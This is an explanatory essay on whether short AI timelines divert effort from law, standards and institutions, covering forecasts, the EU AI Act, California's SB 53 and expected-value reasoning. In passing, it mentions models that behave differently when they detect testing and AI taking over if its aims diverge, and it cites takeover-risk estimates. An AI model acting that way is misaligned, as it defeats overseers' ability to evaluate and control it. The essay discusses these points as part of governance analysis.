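# Do Short AI Timelines Crowd Out Work on Law, Standards and Institutions?

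## What does it mean for short timelines to crowd out legal and institutional work?

An AI timeline is a person's estimate of when artificial intelligence will become powerful enough to transform the world. Some researchers, company heads and funders now expect this within about five years. Statutes, technical standards and public institutions can easily take longer than that to create, so people who expect transformative AI that soon might put their effort elsewhere. Whether they do this is a separate question from whether they should.

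A lawyer who wants to reduce the dangers of AI might have to choose between two offers. One is a six-year post researching liability doctrine, the rules courts use to decide who pays when a product or service causes harm. The other is a six-month contract advising an AI company on its internal rules for releasing new models. If AI transforms the world in 2040, the research will have had years to influence judgments and contracts, and the six months of advice will seem minor by comparison. If the transformation comes at the end of 2028, the research will be a third done, and the release rules may be among the few things the lawyer could have changed in time.

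In this debate, transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation. Toby Ord, an Oxford AI governance researcher, gives three examples in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims diverged from ours, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because most plans need to produce results before such a change, and any that come to fruition afterwards will probably face heavy disruption. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A system could reach that level of ability some time before it had much effect on courts, jobs or governments.

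A timeline is a probability distribution over the dates when transformative AI might arrive, though people usually quote only its median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Someone has short timelines if they think transformative AI is likely within about five years, or at least give it a large chance. They can consistently also believe that it may be decades away. Early in 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for expecting AI soon, gave a median of 2030 for AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but still put a one-in-ten chance on a wait of more than 25 years.

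### The work in contention

Testing an AI model before its release involves every kind of work that competes for the lawyer's time. Technical researchers work out how to test, including how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being examined. Company policy determines whether a firm runs the tests and who can hold back a model that fails. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, noted in *Import AI 405* (2025) that companies still did such testing voluntarily in March 2025. A statute would make the tests compulsory. A standard, an agreed specification from a standards body, would define what a test must contain and what counts as a pass. Institutional reform goes further than any single law. It might give an agency engineers who can read the results, or give a court the procedures to hear a company's challenge to them.

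Everything on that list except the technical research is governance work, meaning work on the rules for AI and on the bodies that make and enforce them. Both of the lawyer's offers are governance work, but they differ in lead time, the time between starting work and its having an effect. Slow work has a lead time of about five years or more, and much of it is unrelated to law. Ord's examples include founding a research field, finishing a doctorate, writing a book and climbing the ranks of a government. An early date weakens the case for basic technical research as much as for work on liability doctrine, but it leaves time for a bill that could pass next year.

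Economists say that public borrowing crowds out private investment when it draws away money that firms would have used. Similarly, short timelines crowd out legal and institutional work if believing in them leads people to shift effort from that work to other things. If the belief leads people to put more effort into the work, it crowds the work in.

Governance's share of AI safety work can shrink while the number of people doing it grows. Suppose that 100 people work on AI safety, 40 of them on governance, and that some years later 500 do, 150 of them on governance. The share has dropped from 40% to 30%, but nearly four times as many people work on governance. The number falls only if the share shrinks by a larger factor than the total grows. These figures are invented, but the field has grown. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI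 governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

A critic could answer that 200 people would be working on governance if its share of the field had stayed constant, so the field is 50 short. Whether short timelines crowded out those 50 depends on why the other 400 people joined the field. If they joined because they were alarmed about an early date, then without that alarm the field might still have only its original 40 governance workers. In that case, the belief would have increased the number of people working on governance while reducing their share of the field.

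### Less work, different work, too little work

The complaint that short timelines crowd out law can mean people with short timelines do less governance work than they otherwise would. It can also mean they do different governance work, which is quicker and closer to the companies. Or it can mean they do less governance work than they should.

To show that short timelines reduce the amount of legal and institutional work, evidence has to link changes in that work to people's forecasts. For individuals, the best evidence would follow the same people over time and record what they worked on before and after their forecasts changed. Comparing different people is weaker evidence because jobs shape forecasts too. For example, an engineer at an AI company may expect AI soon because of what she sees at work. For funders, researchers would want grant records sorted by type of work, along with the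 reasons for each shift, since a foundation may cut its policy grants because a programme failed or another donor stepped in. Governments are harder to study because they need not commit to any date, so a researcher may have to infer their beliefs from speeches and then check whether budgets, agency staffing and bills reflect them. At every level, more capable models are a confounder, because they can shorten forecasts and also alarm voters and legislators. Governance work may therefore grow as timelines shorten, even if the forecasts themselves lead people to leave it.

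Short timelines can change the kind of legal and institutional work people do without reducing the amount. In March 2025 Clark expected powerful AI to arrive probably within the current US presidential term, and sorted policy ideas by whether they would still be worthwhile if that forecast was wrong. Some were "no regret" measures: building up outside bodies to measure and evaluate AI, government monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and better security at AI developers. These help whether powerful AI comes in 2030 or 2040. Clark thought they would almost certainly fall short if it came in 2026 or 2027, and listed others that a very early date might justify. Companies could adopt security so strict that it makes life unpleasant for their staff. Governments could require third-party testing before release. Advocates could dramatise particular misuses of AI to get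 policymakers' attention. All of these have downsides if the date is wrong, and all could provoke a backlash. Clark saw an early example of such a backlash in the fight over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

Compulsory testing requires a law, so in Clark's classification short timelines are a reason for more legislation, though of a blunter kind. Counting governance jobs would not reveal such a shift. To detect it, a researcher has to know when people expect their projects to produce results, whether a funder is funding a one-year campaign or a ten-year academic post, and whether a government is signing voluntary agreements with companies or setting up a permanent agency.

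Showing that people do too little governance work requires a standard for how much they should do, as well as a record of what they do, because a decline might be sensible. A lawyer is right to drop a reform that cannot take effect before transformative AI and will not matter afterwards. People may also neglect institutions whatever timelines they believe in, in which case short timelines are not the cause. Ord argues for planning for a wide range of dates, with different people covering different ones. On that view, neglect has to be judged across the whole field, since a lawyer who ignores liability doctrine may have a colleague working on it. Ord suspects that the people already working on AI's risks may have gone beyond hedging against an early date to betting on it, but is unsure because the field's full portfolio is hard to know.

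Ord makes the opposite complaint about governments, arguing in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that they still give too little weight to AGI arriving early. Governments also have no substitute, because researchers and charities cannot pass statutes if legislatures don't, however they divide the work among themselves.

### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

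The best-known recent forecasts are more than a decade apart, in part because they are forecasts of different events.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In August, the most bullish of them had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a report in which METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice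 as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the acceleration.

Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though they want one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The forecast date therefore depends partly on policy, and a person can expect superhuman AI in 2027 *if nobody acts* without having given up on law. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the direction of the update but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also said that any plan that fails if events take longer is a bad plan.

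Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts something more modest called "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years later. In December 2025 he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and in September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with that figure, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. If minimal AGI came in 2028, Legg's spacing would put full AGI between about 2031 and 2034, around the time our lawyer finishes the research post.

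Ord's median estimate is 2038 for AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the pace of scientific progress. Ord's 80% interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred, and Ord does not rule out arrival within nine months. Wiblin published the interview containing these estimates in August 2026 but recorded it on 2 July, before the METR report that shifted the AI Futures Project's timelines.

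The gap between 2027 and 2038 is partly a matter of definition, since a company can automate its research before the world's rate of progress changes. The rest is disagreement about what happens next. Lifland and colleagues expect AI researchers to build better AI researchers in an accelerating loop, while Ord thinks such a loop is real and dangerous but unlikely to produce an explosion. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the RAND Corporation, find both kinds of difference across the field. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But even when people in the same organisation have similar training and use the same data and definition, they still reach very different conclusions.

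Other public forecasts fall between these dates or beyond them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted in November that by 2030 AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in June, in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, that AGI will not come this decade. He used a demanding definition of AGI as a system with every cognitive capability that humans have.

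### How far the dates have moved

Marcus took that definition from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Hassabis's own estimate for human-level AI moved from five to ten years away in December 2025, to around 2030 in May 2026, to two to three years away by October. Hassabis also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and economists take the technology more seriously, so a public forecast can itself be an attempt to encourage policy work rather than crowd it out.

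Timelines have shortened more over a longer period. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five in five years. In "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" (*Rising Tide*, 1 April 2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s jarring. Ege Erdil, one of the better-known holders of long timelines, told Patel that same year in *AGI is still 30 years away* to expect human-level AI in 2045 or later.

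The essay's opening, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, explains what "short timelines" used to mean. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might come within their lifetimes, perhaps in 10 or 20 years. Their opponents saw no sign that it would come in the next 30 years and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. One reader replied on the forum that views had changed mainly in tech circles. Two months earlier, the reader said, a room of computational physicists had laughed at the idea that AI might soon replace them.

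According to Toner, the early camp wanted safety research, tighter security at AI companies and an international consensus on which systems are too dangerous to build. It argued that work should start at once because these could take years or decades. An early date for advanced AI was then a standard argument for slow work. That reasoning holds up well if the date is twenty years away, but if it is two years away, the time such work takes can lead a person to abandon it altogether. Any evidence about "people with short timelines" therefore needs to include the year they held that view, because many people given that label in 2020 would count as sceptics today if they hadn't changed their predictions.

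The dates have also moved in both directions. Kokotajlo's timelines lengthened after work on *AI 2027* began. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median forecast for when an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed, and the jump to 2027 came three months later. A six-year project outlasts many such revisions. A lawyer who took up liability doctrine at the end of 2020 would be finishing about now, but when they started, even the people with short timelines mostly talked of ten or twenty years.

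## Is there time for laws, standards and institutions to take effect?

A lawyer who turns down the six-year post on liability doctrine because AI may transform the world first is relying on an argument like this:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within N years.
2. This reform will take longer than N years to have an effect.
3. Work that has its effect after transformative AI arrives is worth little.
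4. So it is better to work on something faster.

A small chance that advanced AI arrives within N years is a poor reason to drop a reform that would pay off if it arrives later. How much to discount the reform's value for that chance is a separate calculation. Reforms that come too late for the arrival itself could also be valuable, if courts and legislatures survive the change and still need good rules. Whether reforms take longer than N years is easier to check, because there are dates for past attempts to make laws and standards.

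Whether there is time depends on when you start and stop counting. A law is drafted and adopted, companies prepare to comply, and then it is enforced. Any of these stages can take years. For someone choosing a job, the count starts on the day they join. A lawyer who joins the negotiations over a bill a year before they end waits one year for the result, even if the bill took four.

### The argument as people made it in 2022

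*AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022) states the argument most clearly. Siméon Campos, who posted it as simeon_c in December 2022, supplied the ideas, and Amber Dawn Ace wrote them up. They compared a world in which AGI arrives before 2030 with one in which it arrives later. For the early world, they gave a 70% chance that national government policy would have no strong positive effect. They argued that governments are slow and that politicians take up a cause only when their constituents care about it, so advocates would first have to shift public opinion. They thought a big enough shift would probably take more than seven years.

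They used "strong" to mean measures in the same class as "Constrain labs to airgap and box their SOTA models while they train them". Under such a measure, a government would force companies to keep their most advanced models in a closed environment, off outside networks, until training was over. A law that made companies publish their safety plans would be much too weak to count.

Campos and Ace favoured working on the companies' own rules instead. They thought that fewer than 15 companies could build AGI before 2030, and that some of the leading ones already had governance teams that worried about the danger. They were 75% confident that company governance was more promising if AGI came early than if it came late, because later there would be more companies to persuade and governments would be competing too. They thought standards and audits probably suited a late arrival better, because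 writing standards and building an audit system without loopholes takes a long time. They weren't very confident of this, partly because they thought China was more likely to lead by then. If it did, Western rules would depend on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of firms elsewhere to follow EU rules so that they can sell in Europe.

One reader objected that companies rarely accept costly safeguards voluntarily, and do so when a powerful state makes the safeguards a condition of selling there or threatens fines. If that is right, company governance can't replace law under short timelines, because it only works when law backs it. Campos conceded that smaller start-ups were a worry, but still thought that too many people were working on national policy and too few on the companies.

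Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised the same timing problem in the comments under a post from that week. A reader of Karnofsky (2022), *Racing through a minefield*, had asked whether building new experimental institutions, or tools such as prediction markets, was too slow to help with AI. Karnofsky replied that better institutions were a good goal but the "timelines don't match up" problem was big.

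Karnofsky gave a second reason, which would hold even if AGI were fifty years away. It is very hard to find a reform that would improve decisions in general, because nobody can predict the long-run effects of, say, a new voting system as circumstances change. Karnofsky preferred to work out first which specific measures would reduce the biggest risks, and then ask which institutional changes would help the world judge and adopt them. That led Karnofsky to AI safety standards, work that Campos and Ace thought better suited to later dates. So people who accepted the lead-time argument could still disagree about what it ruled out.

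### More than six years for Europe's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, by their capabilities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives its timeline. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Bans on the worst practices applied from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and most of the rest from 2 August 2026. The Commission and national authorities gained their enforcement powers on the same day, as The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates* reported.

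The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or that banks use to assess credit. These duties were also due to apply in August 2026, but the Act leaves the engineering detail to harmonised standards, which did not yet exist. A company that follows one of these standards can presume that its system meets the matching legal requirement. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the new one was August 2026, the month in which companies were supposed to start complying.

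The standards committee explained the delay in a September 2025 presentation, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The subject was highly complex, and nobody had written standards like these before. Participants from more than 20 countries, including businesses, researchers, consumer groups and charities, had to agree on the content. The work drew so much interest that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard.

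The first finished standard was EN 18286, which covers how a company manages the quality of its AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October. That was nearly three and a half years after the original request. Between adoption and legal effect, the Commission has to check a standard against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The other standards, including those on risk management and cybersecurity, were still in development in October.

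By then legislators had moved the deadline. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2026. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they blamed the delay on late standards and guidance and on the late creation of national authorities. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. Those inside products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to the availability of standards, but the final text sets fixed dates, so the rules should start even if more standards are late.

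The institutions were also behind schedule. In early 2026 the European Commission missed its deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, and Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that several member states had not named a body to enforce the EU AI Act.

Many high-risk systems will still escape the rules in December 2027. The Act exempts those already on the market unless their makers change them significantly, and if one unit was sold before the deadline, every later unit of the same model and design is exempt too. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that a hiring system sold before the deadline might stay outside the law indefinitely. This gives companies a reason to rush risky products to market. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply, but not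 until August 2030 according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), and parts of the EU's own large databases have until the end of that year.

High-risk systems will wait more than six years between the law's proposal and its application, and full coverage will take longer still. The law's design may explain some of the delay. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act demanded too much of high-risk systems from the start. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes in the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has mainly gained time. If the Act did demand too much, a lighter law might have taken effect on schedule.

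The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, the part that matters most to people who worry about AGI, has a better record. The Parliament and the Council added it to the 2021 proposal during negotiations, and it has applied since August 2025. The Omnibus did not postpone it, as the National Law Review pointed out. By October 2026 the Commission had still not requested any standards for these models, and pointed companies to a code of practice instead. Developers who follow the code don't get the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would give them, but the rules could start applying before any standards were written.

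### Under a year in California

California and New York moved much faster. A California state senator introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, rather than California's 15 days. Legislators introduced it in March 2025, the governor signed it in December, and it is due to apply from 1 January 2027.

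Twelve months understates how long SB 53 took, because its sponsor had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Counting from the start of that bill, California needed almost two years. SB 53 also asked for relatively little. Several companies were already publishing safety policies voluntarily, and the law made this compulsory. No new technical standard or certification body had to be created first. Earlier work on company policy had in effect supplied some of the law's content, which complicates the choice Campos and Ace offered between company policy and law.

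A standards document can also be written quickly if compliance is voluntary. In January 2021 the US Congress instructed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and NIST published it two years later. NIST consulted widely but could settle the text itself, without a vote among national standards bodies.

| Law or standard | Drafting begins | Final text | Duties apply | Enforcement |
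|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | During negotiations on the 2021 proposal | July 2024 | August 2025 | From August 2026 |
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | 2021 | July 2024 | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | From December 2027 |
| EN 18286 (European standard) | May 2023 (request) | July 2026 | Voluntary; legal effect from October 2026 | Only through the AI Act |
| SB 53 (California) | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | From January 2026 |
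| RAISE Act (New York) | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | January 2021 | January 2023 | Voluntary | None |

Whether reform takes longer than N years therefore depends on the reform and on N. When Campos and Ace wrote, "before 2030" left seven years, and the duties under every law in the table start within that time. For someone who now accepts the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, N is about one. A new bill on the scale of SB 53 might just take effect in that time, but a new law on the scale of the AI Act could not. Campos and Ace's argument is much stronger today than when they made it, even though governments have since moved faster than they expected.

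### How the 2022 forecast looks now

Nobody can score the 70% forecast yet, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2030 and concerns the effects of policy, which may come later than the laws themselves. It looks sound so far, since nothing in the table would make a company isolate a model during training.

Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes outside audits of AI companies, was even more pessimistic early in 2026. Brundage wrote in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that industry lobbying had weakened both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. SB 53 required a company to publish a safety policy, but the policy could be worthless. From 2027 the RAISE Act would require the policy to be detailed, though it could still be bad. Nobody outside the company had to check whether staff followed it. Brundage thought the EU's law might not last either, because American political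 pressure could weaken its enforcement. Brundage's work makes the lack of required audits an natural thing to notice, and the piece gives little credit to SB 53's penalties for companies that break their own frameworks, although those penalties are a weak safeguard when the frameworks themselves are weak.

The forecast has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Campos and Ace expected little from governments because public opinion would need more than seven years to shift, but California had a law on frontier AI in less than three. If Brundage is right that the law is weak because companies fought it, a strong law may be unlikely whatever the date of AGI, since lobbyists can use extra years as well as advocates can. Karnofsky's doubts about finding good reforms would also apply on any timeline. Someone who leaves policy work because of such doubts is not leaving because of short timelines,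 even if they expect AGI soon.

Campos and Ace also gave advice that could help their forecast come true. If AGI was coming before 2030, they leaned (at 60%) against warning the general public about its risks, because alarm about such a powerful technology might draw governments into the race to build it. But they had also said that strong American policy would need public support, so campaigners who followed their advice would have made such policy less likely.

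### What can go faster

Legislators can adopt a law quickly when they face a deadline. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* predicted that the AI Act would be difficult to amend. Postponing the high-risk rules turned out to be fairly easy, but many companies wanted the postponement, and an amendment to tighten the Act would have had less support. In an analysis that Soares cites, two campaign groups found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs.

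The same amendment also shows how quickly a narrow ban can take effect. During its passage, the Parliament proposed banning AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban, along with one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission's original proposal. It needed no harmonised standard. Companies already have to take "reasonable and adequate" precautions, although regulators and courts still have to work out what that means as cases come up.

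Standards bodies can also cut procedure. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025), in the autumn of 2025 the board that oversees the European committee put other AI projects on hold and asked for small groups of experienced experts to finish drafts. It also allowed a standard to skip the final formal vote if the public consultation (the enquiry) went well. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next edition. The organisations called the step exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reported complaints that smaller drafting groups and fewer steps would weaken the principle of consensus, and some drafters thought the shortcut would seriously harm standard-setting.

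Publishing early and fixing problems later is close to what Karnofsky (2024) recommended for managing AI risks in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. This is easy when a company can revise its own policy the following month. It is harder with a harmonised standard, because companies that follow a flawed edition can still presume that they comply with the law until someone replaces that edition. Even with the shortcut, EN 18286 only took legal effect a year after the board agreed its package in mid-October 2025.

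Removing a vote doesn't speed up a committee that hasn't worked out what to write. If nobody knows how to test a system for some kind of bias, the committee has to wait for the research or leave the test vague. Adding people can even slow a committee down at first, as the European one found when many newcomers to standards drafting joined.

Enforcement has the same problem with staffing. A parliament can create an authority in one vote, but the authority then has to compete with AI companies for engineers who understand the systems. In the Omnibus, legislators urged the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent technical staff. They also gave the Office up to four months to tell a national authority whether it would take up a request to act. Brundage thinks there are also too few qualified auditors to examine hundreds of AI companies rigorously, and that they should therefore concentrate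 on a few dozen at most.

How long companies need to comply is partly a political choice. They can start before a law applies, so the law can change their behaviour years before its official start. CMS, for example, advised its clients to plan around the draft standards and expect late changes. But a company that redesigned its hiring software for August 2026 spent money that a rival saved by waiting, so more companies may wait the next time the EU sets a deadline.

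## How should slow work be valued when the arrival date is uncertain?

Some laws take a year and others more than six, but the lawyer choosing between liability research and a company contract doesn't know how many years are left. Comparing each job's lead time with a single forecast date would ignore most of the forecast. The lawyer needs the chance that each job pays off before transformative AI arrives, and an estimate of what it would be worth if it came too late. One formula combines the two:

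expected value = V × [S(L) + r × (1 − S(L))]

V is the project's payoff if it takes effect before transformative AI arrives. L is the project's lead time in years, and S(L) is the chance that transformative AI has not arrived after L years. If it has, the project keeps a share r of V. In the extreme version of the case against slow reform, r is zero and late work is worth nothing.

Suppose a fast project has a payoff of 1 after one year, and a slow project has a payoff of 3 after six years. The table compares them under three invented forecasts.

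| Forecast | S(1) | S(6) | Fast, r = 0 | Slow, r = 0 | Fast, r = 0.25 | Slow, r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late arrival | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 2.25 | 0.98 | 2.44 |
| Middling | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.43 |
| Early arrival | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

With r at zero, the slow project is worth more than twice as much as the fast one under the late forecast, slightly more under the middling one, and less than half as much under the early one. The slow project's payoff is three times as large, so it is worth less than the fast one only when S(6) is below a third of S(1). To be worth as much as the fast project, a slow one needs a payoff about 1.3 times as large under the late forecast, 2.8 times under the middling one, and seven times under the early one.

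The share of its value that a project keeps after transformative AI arrives, r, matters most when the arrival date is early. Under the early forecast, the slow project is again worth more than the fast one if r is above one sixth for both. Under the late forecast, r makes little difference because both projects will probably finish before transformative AI arrives. Two lawyers who agree that it is coming soon could therefore still choose different jobs, because one expects courts to keep applying liability doctrine afterwards and the other expects AI to make the research pointless.

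The choice also depends on what the lawyer would do after the fast project ended. If they could follow it with five equally good ones, the six together would beat the slow project under all three forecasts with r at zero. Slow work needs a larger payoff when the alternative is a series of good short projects rather than just one.

Slow projects can also produce some of their value before they finish. The liability researcher might publish an article in the second year that is useful on its own, long before the full project is done. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to* describes people who abandon projects whose impact might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and end up with something worse. They treat the median date as a deadline, when they should count a project's impact over its whole life, including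 in futures where AI arrives later than the median. The post gives no figure for how many people do this.

### A book that keeps 80% of its value

In the March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord made a similar calculation for writing a book. A book needs about five years to have a real impact, including time to plan it, win a contract, write it and wait for the publisher, then a year or more for readers to respond. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a new book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no risk of arriving too late. After finishing *The Precipice*, a book about the biggest risks to humanity, Ord had assumed there was no time for another, but now thinks this gave too much weight to the risk of being too late.

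Ord also allows for a second discount, because AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so work that has its effect soon may count for more. In some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Ord guesses that if someone's best option before these discounts would take five to ten years to have an effect, it would still be their best after both discounts about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

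That guess of "several times better" is easily enough under the late forecast in the table, which is close to Ord's own, but it may not be enough under the early one, where the slow project needs seven times the payoff. Ord has no data on how far people's best options exceed their second best, and the examples are successes. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Growth like that can give a slow project a very large payoff, but a fair estimate would also include the organisations that started at the same time and folded.

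Even a forecaster who expects AI soon can have reason to choose slow work. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo put the chance of AI as good as top experts within a year at 10%. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's distribution implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. That leaves a 37% chance that such AI has not arrived by January 2033, nearly seven years after Ord's essay. With r at zero, a slow project that finished then with a payoff of 3 would be worth 1.11, compared with 0.90 for the fast project. The slow project might not be worth more today, because the AI Futures Project's November forecast gives such AI a higher chance of arriving in the first year than the early forecast in the table does.

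Ord suspects that people working on transformative AI underrate work that needs five or more years. Ord bases this on the argument about value and on an impression that people call for work on very early arrival dates much more often than for work on late ones.

Ord also expects late arrival to change which plans are worth making. By 2035 the United States will have held two more presidential elections. Unemployment may be in double digits, different companies may lead in AI, and voters may accept rules that they would reject today. Ord therefore advises people who plan for late dates to be more open to ideas that could not work in today's world, and less willing to compromise their values to please the people who now run companies and governments. This gives the lawyer a reason to draft a statute that no legislature would pass this year.

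### When the same work matters more

The formula gives a project the same payoff whenever AI arrives, as long as the project finishes first. But a safety law might prevent a disaster in one future and be redundant in another. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares how much impact a strategy would have, which they call its "leverage", if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison leaves out how likely each date is, so anyone using the results still has to weight them by a forecast.

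People often argue that early dates offer the most leverage because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then and the danger of AI seizing control is greater. MacAskill and Taylor add that preventing a takeover is worth more if the world it saves goes on to do well. For work on preventing takeover:

leverage = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

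Other work would improve the future even if no takeover was coming, for example by making it harder for a few people to seize power with AI's help. For that:

leverage = improvement in the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

If the future without a takeover were worth 50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

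They expect that the later AI automates its own research, the slower progress will be afterwards. Institutions would then get more warning and time to respond, and could use AI they controlled to help find solutions. A surprise coup would also be less likely. But they think China is more likely to lead in AI by 2045, and that Chinese dominance would carry a higher risk of extreme concentration of power. A later date also means more years of exposure to war and engineered pandemics before very advanced AI can help prevent them.

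Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of the future if there is no takeover by multiplying the chances of meeting four conditions: no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, no other catastrophe intervenes, enough people with good values hold power, and society avoids serious mistakes in developing and combining those values. Taylor's estimates were 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045, while MacAskill's were 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. The 2035 future is worth 29% more than the 2027 one by Taylor's estimates and 54% more by MacAskill's.

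These estimates are fragile. Taylor gave a 57% chance of clearing the good-values hurdle in the 2027 world and MacAskill gave 16%, which accounts for most of the fivefold gap between their totals. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, so the advantage of 2035 over 2045 is closer to 75% than to the 93% in the note. MacAskill and Taylor call several of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They also estimated only one of the two factors in the takeover formula and did not put a number on the other, which is how much anyone could reduce the risk in each world.

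Their advice for people who already know the field and can start at once therefore depends on a judgement that these people can reduce takeover risk much more if AI arrives early, by enough to outweigh the better future they expect if it arrives in 2035. They advise funders to aim closer to 2035, because new projects and researchers take time to develop and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027. For work that improves the future in ways other than reducing takeover risk, they tentatively suggest dates like 2045, because they think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives late.

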